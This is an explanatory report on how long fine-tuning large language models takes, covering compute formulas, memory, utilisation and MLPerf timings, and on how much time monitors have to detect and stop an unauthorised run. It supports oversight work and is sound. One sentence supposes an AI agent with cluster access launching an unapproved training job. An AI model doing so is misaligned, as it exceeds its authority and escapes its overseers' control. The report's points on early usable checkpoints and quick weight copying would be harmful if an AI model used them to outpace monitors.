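# How long fine-tuning a large model takes, and how much time that leaves to stop an unauthorised run

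## What is a fine-tuning run, and when can someone still stop it?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further to change its behaviour. It usually takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to build the model, and a run can last anywhere from minutes to weeks. Companies, universities and hobbyists do it every day for routine, lawful purposes, such as teaching a chatbot to sort customer complaints. Sometimes, though, an owner, a contract, a law or an international agreement forbids a particular run. To stop such a run, someone has to notice it and halt it before it produces a model the operator can keep.

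### Weights, steps and chips

A language model is, for practical purposes, a file of billions of numbers, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the public release of models, explains that the weights contain what the model has learned. Anyone who has the file can therefore run the model, copy it or train it again. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

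Training changes the weights in small steps. In each step, the software passes a batch of tokens through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves them all slightly. On Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the company Thinking Machines, customers use one command to compute the adjustments and another to apply them. A run can take anywhere from a handful of steps to many thousands. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, and AI chips such as NVIDIA's H100 do huge numbers of these operations at once. Chips built for data centres also have fast links to one another, so hundreds can share one run. From time to time, the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights that is itself a usable model.

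Pretraining builds the initial model, mostly by having it predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The research institute Ai2 gave unusually full timings for its model Olmo 3 in the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025). Pretraining took about 47 days on up to 1,024 H100s, and everything afterwards took about nine days, including repeat runs to find good settings.

In supervised fine-tuning, the operator supplies examples of the desired output. Stanford RCpedia's guide *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* describes a case with 98,000 Reddit posts, each paired with the name of its forum. A model with 8 billion weights named the right forum for 41% of test posts before training and 78% afterwards. The training cost less than $5. Far smaller datasets can also have an effect. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and mentions improvements with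 50 to 100.

The Stanford run was cheap partly because it used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. An adapter is often only a few hundred megabytes, and anyone with the same base model can load it.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes how the model produces several attempts at each task, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The model has to generate these rollouts before it can learn from them, so RL jobs tend to take longer than supervised ones.

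### Five situations

A run is unauthorised when the model's owner, the hardware's owner, a law or an agreement does not permit it. Who can see it depends mostly on whose machines it uses.

The first case is a customer of a developer's fine-tuning service, who uploads examples and gets a tuned model back. Contracts set different limits. Thinking Machines' *tml free research api tier terms of service*, for instance, forbid customers to fine-tune the company's own proprietary models or obtain their weights. The developer sees the account, the data, the job and the result, and can cancel the job at any point. Microsoft screens the training data before the job runs and evaluates the tuned model before anyone can deploy it. OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks it if too many answers fail. Other services are continuing, but OpenAI is phasing out its own. It shut out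 organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026 and will accept no new self-serve jobs from its remaining customers after 6 January 2027.

When a customer rents cloud chips and supplies the weights and code, the cloud provider sees much less of the run. It knows who is paying, for how many chips and for how long, but does not ordinarily inspect what the chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, finds that providers already collect the core data that oversight would need. But each provider's records cover only its own rentals, so nobody adds up what one customer rents from several providers. A provider can cut off a customer quickly once it has a reason to.

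When someone owns the chips and holds the weights, no provider can observe the run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that anyone can download advanced open models, which tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. Fine-tuning open models is usually permitted and becomes unauthorised only where a licence or law forbids the particular use, whereas fine-tuning stolen weights is unauthorised whatever the use. The outsiders who might have evidence of the run are the chip seller, the electricity supplier if the installation is large, and the developer if it notices the theft. Stopping the run would probably take a court order and a visit to the premises. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) designs a monitoring system for large training runs and deliberately excludes small ones, because enforcing rules on them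 through hardware would mean policing citizens' personal computers.

The misuse can also happen inside a developer's own cluster, where an employee, an intruder or an AI agent with the right access starts a job that nobody approved. The staff who run the cluster can see every job in the queue and kill any of them with a command, but they may not notice an unauthorised one because development involves many similar jobs. The Olmo team, for example, ran each stage after pretraining several times with different settings.

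The last case is a state that breaks an agreement it has signed. Its own agencies know about the run and will not stop it. Other governments see only what the agreement entitles them to see, plus whatever their intelligence services find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data centres keep a register of their workloads and account for their chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by hours of use), and that inspectors re-run some of the declared work in a data centre both sides trust. Shavit proposes that the chips themselves log occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory, so that inspectors could later tell whether a forbidden run had taken place in the past few months. Because this evidence comes after the run, it cannot stop it, though it may deter a government from starting one or justify sanctions.

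### Preparation, run, copying out

An attempt in any of these situations has three phases. During preparation, the operator obtains weights, chips and data, and tests the code. The run then lasts from the first training step to the last, and its length depends on the model size, data and chips. Finally, the operator copies the resulting model to somewhere the authorities or the owner cannot reach.

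Copying is normally the shortest phase by far. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a 300-megabyte adapter takes between two and three seconds. The full weights of a model with 32 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take about eight and a half minutes. Little can be done once the file has been copied out because, as Shavit concedes, people can keep copying weights without detection. Some services never release the file. Stanford RCpedia contrasts OpenAI, whose customers can use a tuned model only through OpenAI's servers, with Together AI, whose customers can download the adapter. OpenAI can still block a tuned model a day or a month after the run ends, since it holds the weights.

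The window for intervention is the time between the first observable sign of an attempt and the moment a usable result exists out of reach. Someone can stop the attempt in time only if

**detection delay + decision delay + shutdown delay < window for intervention.**

Detection delay is the time from the first sign of a run until a person or instrument recognises it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a method that identified at least 96% of undisguised training runs from simulated power readings. But power readings cannot show whether anyone gave permission for a run. Decision delay includes finding that out, weighing the risk of a false alarm and getting the consent of whoever has authority to act. Shutdown delay is the time from the order until the chips stop, which may be seconds for a cluster's own staff and days for police who need a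 warrant.

### Why the window can close before the run ends

The deadline for stopping a run is the first checkpoint good enough for the operator's purpose, which can come before the run ends. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* shows that a Tinker customer can save the weights partway through, for example at step 100, and download them while training continues.

How early that comes depends on how the gains build up. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured progress every 100 steps in RL runs, the longest of which used 100,000 chip-hours. They fitted a curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens out. After a run has spent computation C, the share of the total possible gain it has reached is

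1 / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where M is the computation at which the model has made half the gain and B sets how steep the climb is. Suppose B is 2, close to the value of 2.01 they fitted for their own method, and suppose an operator trains until C is three times M. The finished model then has 90% of the possible gain. A checkpoint from halfway through has 69%, or about three-quarters of what the whole run delivers.

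*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most runs end before the gains level off. It fits them with a simpler rule, in which the gain grows with the logarithm of computation. Under this rule, each doubling of computation adds the same gain, so the second half of a run, which is a single doubling, adds no more than any earlier doubling did.

Ai2's first RL runs for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 took about five days. The resulting model, released in November 2025, scored 72.5% on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics contest for school pupils. According to a later update to the release announcement, Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), the team then resumed the best run for another 21 days on 224 chips. This raised the AIME score by only a little over five points, so anyone who wanted a strong mathematics model already had one before the extra three weeks began. The score on IFBench,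 a test of following precise instructions, rose by more than 20 points from 47.6, so an operator who cared about that skill would have had good reason to wait.

Longer training can even make a model worse. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a small model learning from its own outputs averaged 34.0 on four sets of contest problems before training, 35.9 at step 50 and 30.9 at step 250. The best checkpoint was also the earliest one tested, but this is weak evidence about large runs because the improvement was slight and the model tiny.

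An operator who wants a hard new skill may still have nothing worth stealing until well into the run. Khatri and colleagues' curve rises slowly at first, and they left roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours out of their fits because the early readings were less stable.

### Why it can open before the run starts

Preparing for a fine-tuning run leaves traces. Somebody has to buy or rent the chips, and Shavit proposes that the countries producing them account for each one from the factory onwards. A customer of a tuning service has to upload the data, and Microsoft screens it at that point. Stealing a large file of weights may set off an alarm at the developer.

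Some of these signs are clearer than others. A stolen weights file plainly gives someone reason to investigate. Buying chips or downloading open weights looks the same whether the purpose is to sort customer complaints or to train a model in breach of a treaty, and few authorities would act on either alone. Someone misusing a developer's own cluster may leave hardly any trace beforehand, since the weights and the chips are already in one place.

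In an example with invented delays, a company's security team needs 30 minutes to detect an attempt, two hours to decide what to do and ten minutes to shut it down, for a total of 2 hours 40 minutes. A public authority needs two days, five days and one day for the same steps, for a total of eight days. One operator plans a 20-minute run and another plans a 20-day run. Each operator can use a checkpoint from 30% of the way through the run, and each leaves the first sign of preparation three days before training starts. Copying takes negligible time.

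| How one counts the window | 20-minute run | 20-day run |
|---|---|---|
| First step to end of run | 20 minutes: both responders too late | 20 days: both in time |
| First step to usable checkpoint | 6 minutes: both too late | 6 days: company in time, authority two days late |
| First sign of preparation to usable checkpoint | 3 days 6 minutes: company in time, authority too late | 9 days: both in time, authority by one day |

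The authority that believed it had 12 days to spare on the long run is actually two days late, unless it acts on the preparation for the run. The company can stop the short run only before training begins, and only if it treats the early sign as sufficient reason to act. Once the run is under way, faster detection alone would not be enough, because the decision takes two hours. If the company had made the decision in advance and had software apply it, with one minute to detect the run and one minute to shut it down, it would stop even the 20-minute run with four minutes to spare.

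## How do model size, data and chips set the length of a run?

A fine-tuning run involves a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic, so its length depends on how much there is and how fast the chips get through it:

**run length = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)**

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs each second. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a run uses for useful training arithmetic. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time fetching numbers from memory and waiting for one another.

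The formula works in both directions. An operator who knows the model and the data can predict how long a run will take, and an inspector who knows how many chips ran for how long can estimate how much training they did. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a 2025 publication for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, accordingly describes two ways to estimate training computation, one from the model's parameters and one from the hardware. (A parameter, for present purposes, is a weight.)

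### Counting the arithmetic

In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. This takes 2 FLOP per weight for each token, one for a multiplication and one for an addition.

The backward pass works out how to reduce the error, starting at the model's last layer and moving towards the first. At each layer the chips do two calculations. One finds how the error would change if each weight changed. The other finds how it would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the layer before needs for its own calculations. Each takes about as much work as the forward pass, so together they add 4 FLOP. Updating the weights adds very little, because it happens once per batch and not once per token. Training all the weights therefore costs

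**total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.**

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same one-to-two ratio between the forward and backward passes to calculate the compute for its variant of supervised fine-tuning. Each epoch, in which the model trains on the whole dataset once, takes the same amount of compute, so two epochs on 10 million tokens count as 20 million tokens.

LoRA skips calculating how to change the frozen weights, but the error signal still has to pass back through them to reach adapter weights in earlier layers. That leaves about 4 FLOP per parameter per token, plus a little for the adapter. *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, likewise puts LoRA at about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning.

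This saving may not shorten the run. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) timed both methods on a server with eight H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but more memory. At matched settings, each step took almost the same time with either method, because LoRA did less arithmetic but ran at lower utilisation.

The token count has to include the prompts, because the chips must process them even though the model usually learns only from the answers in supervised fine-tuning. In O'Neill and colleagues' customer support dataset, an average example has 5,513 tokens of prompt and 167 of answer. Five thousand such examples come to 28 million tokens, and counting only the answers would underestimate the run by a factor of 34. Another of their datasets, of documentation tasks, has about 23,000 tokens per example, so the same number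 of examples takes about four times as long.

Mixture-of-experts models do much less arithmetic per token than their size suggests. Many of their layers contain alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token, leaving the rest unused. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for English and Indian languages with 31.75 billion parameters, of which 3.31 billion are active for any one token. The formula should count only the active parameters, so each token takes about a tenth of the arithmetic it would in an ordinary model of the same size.

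### Memory decides who can start

The chips have to hold the weights and everything that training needs alongside them, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Most full fine-tuning uses an optimiser (the rule that turns error measurements into new weights) from the Adam family. A common arrangement takes 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself, as a 16-bit number
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error
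- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, so that rounding does not swallow very small changes
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients.

A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes. That would fill 14 H100s and leave no room for the intermediate results of processing text, so 16 chips, or two standard servers, is a realistic minimum. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* similarly reports that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model. Operators can move some of the data held on the chips into a server's ordinary memory, but that slows the run.

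With LoRA, the frozen weights take 2 bytes each, and only the adapter's weights need the full 16 bytes. The frozen part of the 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes, which fits easily on one server with eight chips. Operators can also compress the frozen weights to four bits each, so that they take 35 gigabytes and fit on a single H100. Compression reduces the number of chips needed but not the amount of arithmetic, and the chip has to expand the weights before multiplying with them.

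Two bytes per parameter is a minimum, because some adapters are large. O'Neill and colleagues trained an adapter with 8.9 billion weights for a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters. It was that large because it covered every expert. At 16 bytes each, its weights would take 142 gigabytes, nearly as much as the 159 gigabytes for the frozen model.

A mixture-of-experts design reduces arithmetic but not memory, because the router may pick any expert for the next token and the chips have to hold all of them. A trillion-parameter model with 32 billion active parameters needs only as much arithmetic as a 32-billion-parameter model, but full fine-tuning takes 16,000 gigabytes of memory, or at least 200 H100s. Memory sets the minimum number of chips, and the amount of arithmetic then determines how long they have to run.

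### What utilisation real runs reach

Raj and colleagues measured 31–33% in supervised fine-tuning on 256 H200s. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis by Denain and Wu (2026) for the research institute Epoch AI, assumes 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning on H800s. The H800 is a variant of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips. O'Neill and colleagues reached only single-digit to low-teens percentages. They attribute this partly to splitting every model across all eight chips, even one with 0.6 billion parameters, which leaves each chip with too little work.

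Small models often take longer to train than the formula predicts. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 mathematics examples in about two hours on four H200s. A 1.5-billion-parameter model took about one hour on the same data, but would have taken under half an hour if training time were proportional to model size. Overheads and idle capacity probably accounted for much of the difference.

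The examples below mostly assume 35%, near the top of these ranges, because anyone planning to stop a run should allow for a competent operator. An inexperienced operator would probably do worse, and at 10% every run would take three and a half times as long.

### Three cases

Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens (roughly 7.5 million English words) requires 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Sixteen H100s at 35% utilisation deliver 16 × 989 trillion × 0.35 = 5.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the computation takes 758 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

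The LoRA run needs 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and takes about 17 minutes on eight chips. It takes longer than the full fine-tuning run only because the full run uses sixteen chips. If LoRA steps took as long as full fine-tuning steps, as they did in O'Neill and colleagues' timings, the LoRA run would take 25 minutes.

With a billion tokens, the full run on 16 chips takes 100 times as long, about 21 hours. An operator with 512 chips could finish in about 40 minutes if utilisation stayed at 35%, though adding so many chips normally lowers utilisation.

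The last case is a trillion-parameter model with 32 billion active parameters, also trained on a billion tokens. This requires 6 × 32 billion × 1 billion = 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The experts no longer fit in one server, so tokens travel over slower links between servers, and 20% utilisation is a more cautious assumption. On 256 chips, the run takes 63 minutes.

| Model and data | Method and chips | Total FLOP | Run length | Chip-hours |
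|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 10 million tokens | Full, 16 chips | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 13 minutes | 3.4 |
| 70 billion parameters, 10 million tokens | LoRA, 8 chips | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 17 minutes | 2.2 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens | Full, 16 chips | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 21 hours | 337 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens | Full, 512 chips | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 40 minutes | 337 |
| 1 trillion parameters (32 billion active), 1 billion tokens | Full, 256 chips at 20% | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 63 minutes | 270 |

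The trillion-parameter model takes less arithmetic to fine-tune than the 70-billion-parameter one, because fewer of its parameters are active, but it is harder to fine-tune because it needs more chips. LoRA reduces the number of chips needed, but that number is still an obstacle. If the adapter were as large relative to its model as the one for the 80-billion-parameter model, a LoRA run would need about 3,800 gigabytes of memory. It would fit on 64 chips and take about three hours.

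The cost of a run is unlikely to stop anyone who can rent the chips. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the smallest full run in the table costs $5 to $10, and the billion-token run on the 70-billion-parameter model costs $500 to $1,000.

The imaginary company in the previous section, with its total delay of 2 hours 40 minutes, could stop the 21-hour run. It would miss every other run in the table unless it acted before training began.

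### Long texts, smaller numbers and loading

The rule of 6 FLOP leaves out some of the work of attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. This work grows with the length of the text, so the computation per token rises too. For Raj and colleagues' model, the rule gives about 20 billion FLOP per token. They count 22.8 billion for sequences of 8,192 tokens and 40.9 billion, about twice the rule's estimate, for sequences of 131,072.

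That greatly lengthened their final supervised run, which used the longer sequences. The checkpoint they kept came after 2,400 steps of about 17.6 seconds each, or just under 12 hours on 256 chips. The simple rule would have predicted less than six hours at the same utilisation. Only six of the model's 52 layers use attention, so the rise would probably be steeper in a model that uses it in every layer. Long texts also use more memory, because the chips must keep more intermediate results until the backward pass.

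Smaller number formats can shorten a run because chips process 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones. Denain and Wu use a peak of 1,513 trillion FLOP/s for 8-bit training, about one and a half times the 16-bit figure. At the same utilisation, that would cut the 13-minute run to a little over eight minutes. But training is harder to keep accurate at low precision, and only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, used it.

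Converting a model to 8-bit numbers after training doesn't shorten the run, but it halves the time needed to copy the weights out. Raj and colleagues cut a model's file from 63.5 to 32 gigabytes this way, with almost no average change in benchmark scores.

Before training begins, the software must start and load the weights into the chips' memory. From storage that delivers 5 gigabytes a second, loading takes 28 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model (140 gigabytes) and nearly seven minutes for a trillion-parameter model (2,000 gigabytes). In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, start-up and a final evaluation together added about 30% to the training time, which would add four minutes to the 13-minute run. Only the start-up gives someone more time to stop the run, because the trained weights already exist by the final evaluation.

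### Good data often runs out first

According to the formula, an operator can make a run as long as they like by adding tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, though, the operator may run out of useful examples long before running out of chip time.

O'Neill and colleagues at the AI infrastructure company Baseten tested this as part of a much larger experiment. They started with nine ordinary models from two families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and later added mixture-of-experts models of up to 235 billion. They trained the models on four sets of examples from real customers' tasks, changing one setting at a time. The main comparison covered 1,008 planned runs, each using 5,000 examples for one epoch. They judged the results mainly by validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts answers it did not see in training.

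Full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. An operator with one server therefore loses very little performance by choosing LoRA for jobs like these. That may not hold for very large datasets. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but learned less efficiently once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity.

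O'Neill and colleagues ran separate tests with one, two, four and eight epochs to see how long training remained useful. With 5,000 examples, validation loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs and then rose in every case. By eight epochs it was 40–120% higher on the harder tasks. New examples helped more than repeating old ones. Replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with fewer passes over 10,000, while keeping the total number processed the same, lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

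The results are less clear-cut for an operator who cares only about one narrow task. When an automated judge scored the models on the task itself, their scores held steady or rose through eight epochs, but their general ability to follow instructions declined. One 8-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. An operator who did not mind this damage could train for longer, but would have little reason to. The four datasets were unusually clean because the researchers kept only examples that had passed the customer's own evaluation, and messier data might give different results.

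If two epochs are enough, the size of the dataset limits the useful length of a run. Two epochs of full fine-tuning on the 5,000 customer-support examples would take about 16 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model on eight H100s at 35% utilisation. Changing the batch size would make little difference. O'Neill and colleagues varied it from 8 to 64 examples and found that the time per epoch changed by no more than about 10%, because larger batches mean fewer but slower steps.

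An operator with a few thousand examples will usually finish in minutes or a few hours. Large developers have far more data. Raj and colleagues' final supervised dataset contained about 15 million examples, and a single pass through it took many hours on 256 chips. Reinforcement learning depends less on a stock of examples.

### One run and the whole project

A successful run may come after many others. Denain and Wu found that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

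These estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error. They measure spending, and final runs probably made up a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. The figures include pretraining as well as fine-tuning. They also don't translate directly into time, because a company can run many experiments at once.

A small fine-tuning effort can skip much of this exploration if someone else has published a good recipe. O'Neill and colleagues found that, for LoRA, using one learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each change to the weights) for every model and dataset worked almost as well as tuning it for each. Only 38 of their 1,008 planned runs failed to beat the untrained model, and all 38 used the highest learning rate they tried. Someone who copies their settings for a similar task has a good chance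 of succeeding on the first attempt. Denain and Wu similarly expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai does not.

More ambitious projects still need several attempts. Raj and colleagues recorded about 17,200 chip-hours for the supervised stages that led to their released model. The final stage, up to the checkpoint they kept, took about 3,000 of those. The total excludes tests, retries and discarded runs, including one they abandoned because of an error in splitting the data. An operator trying to teach a model something new would probably face similar setbacks, and each failed run would give an observer another chance to notice.

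For a small job, preparing the data can take much longer than all the training. Baseten spent weeks with each customer's experts building the evaluation used to select training examples. An operator avoids that work if they have a ready-made dataset, or if they need only a few hundred examples and can write them in a day or two.

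## How much faster does a run go with more or newer chips?

According to the run-length formula, doubling the number of chips halves the time if utilisation stays the same, but in practice utilisation falls as chips are added. The best public measurements come from MLPerf Training, a set of timed tests that the industry consortium MLCommons organises. MLCommons (2026) published version 6.0 in June 2026, with results from 24 organisations on 95 systems.

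In one of the tests, each entrant uses LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, to summarise US government reports. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, the score is the clock time until the model's validation loss falls to 0.925. Everyone has to reach the same loss, so nobody can get a better time by training a worse model. Entrants do ten runs, drop the fastest and the slowest, and average the rest, but the averages still vary by about 5%.

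### Sixty-four times the chips, fourteen times the speed

The fastest entries used NVIDIA's GB300 chip. The times below come from Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight*, and the 512-chip time matches NVIDIA's own figure. Efficiency here means the gain in speed divided by the increase in chips.

| GB300 chips | Run length | Speed relative to 8 chips | Efficiency | Chip-hours |
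|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 min 37 s | 1 | 100% | 0.75 |
| 32 | 2 min 28 s | 2.3 | 57% | 1.3 |
| 64 | 1 min 16 s | 4.4 | 56% | 1.3 |
| 512 | 24 s | 14 | 22% | 3.4 |

Going from 8 chips to 64 saves more than four minutes. Adding another 448 saves only 52 seconds.

Different companies submitted these entries with different software and settings, so they are not a controlled experiment. These differences probably explain some odd results. Sixteen GB300s took 4.5 minutes, only a fifth less time than eight chips, and four took 19.3 minutes, more than three times as long as eight.

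A cleaner comparison, with every run on one company's equipment, gives almost the same result. In 2024 the Singapore data centre operator Firmus ran the test on 8, 64 and 512 H100s, and its *MLPerf Training V4.0* gives times of 29.1, 5.4 and 2.1 minutes respectively. Using 64 times as many chips made the run about 14 times faster, an efficiency of 22%.

### What newer chips add

A newer chip shortens the run without making the installation any larger. These are the times with eight NVIDIA chips, using Mujtaba's figures for 2026 and NVIDIA's for the earlier rounds:

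| Eight chips of this type | Round | Run length |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | November 2024 | 27.9 minutes |
| GB200 | June 2025 | 11.1 minutes |
| GB200 | June 2026 | 7.9 minutes |
| GB300 | June 2026 | 5.6 minutes |

That is a fivefold gain in 19 months. Eight GB300s now take about as long as 64 H100s did at Firmus in 2024.

Part of the gain came from software. The GB200 became 1.4 times faster between June 2025 and June 2026, although the chip had not changed. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) reports a 19% improvement in about seven months on the MI355X, a chip from NVIDIA's competitor AMD, largely from doing most of the arithmetic with 4-bit numbers. Eight MI355Xs took 8.3 minutes, so an operator who cannot get NVIDIA's chips loses little time by using AMD's.

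Memory also affects how fast a run goes. Several H100s have to split one copy of Llama 2 70B between them and keep exchanging results. NVIDIA notes that a GB200 can hold the whole model, which removes much of that communication.

The record time for the test, with any number of chips, has fallen more slowly. It improved by a factor of 1.26 between June and November 2024, according to AIwire (2024). It fell from 34 seconds in June 2025 to 24 seconds a year later, a factor of 1.4, while NVIDIA's time with eight chips halved. Faster chips help less in very large installations because arithmetic takes up a smaller part of each step.

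### What the benchmark leaves out

MLPerf times leave out some of the preparation. Entrants first download the model and convert it to the right format, which needs about 270 gigabytes of disk space according to *Reproducing AMD MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026). The data is already split into tokens when they receive it. Before timing begins, they may also run a short warm-up on made-up data to prepare the chips' software, then reset the model. In the paper's log of another test from the same round, 70 seconds passed between the end of initialisation and the start of the clock. A similar delay would be almost three times as long as the record run.

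An observer might notice some of this preparation, but it won't necessarily happen on the machines that do the training. NVIDIA points out that any computer can prepare the data and weights, generally without an AI chip.

The job is also small. By the run-length formula, its 28 minutes on eight H100s is enough for roughly 17 million tokens at 35% utilisation, or 24 million at 50%. A billion-token job would take around 50 times as long. On that basis, 512 GB300s would need about 20 minutes and eight would need nearly five hours.

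Finally, the entrants are experts who have spent months on this one task, so an ordinary operator with an unfamiliar model would be slower. For example, AMD's engineers found that training with 4-bit numbers alone did not reach the required loss, so their software switches to 8-bit numbers partway through the run. They wrote special code to make the switch without running out of memory.

The expertise is easy to copy for this model, though. AMD published its software and settings, and it says in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* that its partners' results on the two language-model tests came within 6% of its own.

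### Two minutes for DeepSeek-V3

In the same round, the cloud company CoreWeave completed a test based on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s. This does not mean that anyone can build such a model in two minutes.

The test covers only a small part of pretraining (MLCommons, 2026). Entrants start with weights that DeepSeek trained and MLCommons then adjusted for 50 steps to suit a different way of splitting text into tokens. The clock stops when the loss reaches 3.6.

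NVIDIA reports a speed of 6,338 tokens per second per chip for this model. If all 8,192 chips sustained that speed, they would process about 6.2 billion tokens in two minutes. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, and each trillion would take more than five hours.

The result is a better guide to fine-tuning, because entrants take a finished model and train it on a few billion more tokens, which is a large fine-tuning job by most standards. Anyone with 8,192 of the newest chips could do a job of that size in minutes, but very few organisations have that many.

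The DeepSeek test also makes better use of extra chips. CoreWeave's time fell from 5.54 minutes on 2,048 chips to 2.02 minutes on 8,192, so four times as many chips made the run about 2.7 times faster, or 69% of a perfect speed-up. Each step in that test processes at least 15,360 sequences of text, which provides plenty of work for every chip. By contrast, NVIDIA's *Llama 2 70B LoRA* describes a set-up for the fine-tuning test in which 512 H100s share a batch of 64 examples.

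### Chips have to wait for one another

The simplest way to use more chips is to give each group of them a copy of the model and a share of the batch. At the end of a step, the groups combine the changes they have calculated, so that every copy stays the same. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, work out how much traffic this creates. With N copies of a model that has P trainable weights, each copy must receive

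**2 × P × (N − 1) ÷ N**

numbers per step, which is close to 2P once there are more than a few copies. Doubling the copies halves the arithmetic each one has to do but leaves this traffic almost unchanged. Communication therefore takes up a growing share of the step.

In full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model, each copy of the model receives about 140 billion numbers per step, or 280 gigabytes at two bytes each. With the benchmark's LoRA adapter, which has about 55 million weights, each copy receives only 0.22 gigabytes.

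But a batch of 64 examples can occupy only 64 copies of the model. To use 512 chips, NVIDIA has eight chips work on each example. These eight divide up the text and the calculations inside each layer, so they have to exchange partial results throughout the model's 80 layers. LoRA does not remove this traffic, because the chips still have to calculate with the frozen weights.

Software can hide some of the delay by sending one set of results while the chips calculate the next. Even so, the networking company Cisco reported only 76–80% efficiency each time it doubled the number of chips in its pretraining tests.

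### Bigger batches stop helping

An operator could avoid splitting examples by putting more of them in each batch. Each extra copy of the model would then have a full example to work on, and the run would need fewer steps.

This works up to a point. The examples in a batch each suggest a slightly different change to the weights, and averaging them gives a better estimate of the right direction. Once the estimate is good, adding more examples barely improves it. Sam McCandlish and colleagues described the trade-off in 2018 with a formula that engineers still use:

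**(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1**

S is the number of steps needed to reach a given quality, and E is the number of examples processed in those steps. S_min is the fewest steps that could be enough, however large the batches, and E_min is the fewest examples that could be enough, however small the batches. The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min. At that size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum number of examples.

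Suppose S_min is 100 steps and the critical batch size is 64. A run with batches of 64 takes 200 steps and processes 12,800 examples. With batches of 512, it takes about 113 steps and processes 57,600 examples. Using eight times as many chips makes the run less than twice as fast and requires 4.5 times as much computation.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise showed how much an oversized batch can slow training when it trained a 405-billion-parameter model on a single rack of GB300s, in an MLPerf division with looser rules. Its first run took 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up phase, in which training starts with small changes to the weights, cut this to 158 minutes. Reducing the batch size as well cut it to 50 minutes.

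A small dataset makes large batches harder to use. Processing 57,600 examples from a dataset of 5,000 would take more than 11 passes through the data, and O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss rose after about two. If the operator makes only one pass, a larger batch means fewer updates to the weights, so the model may not learn enough.

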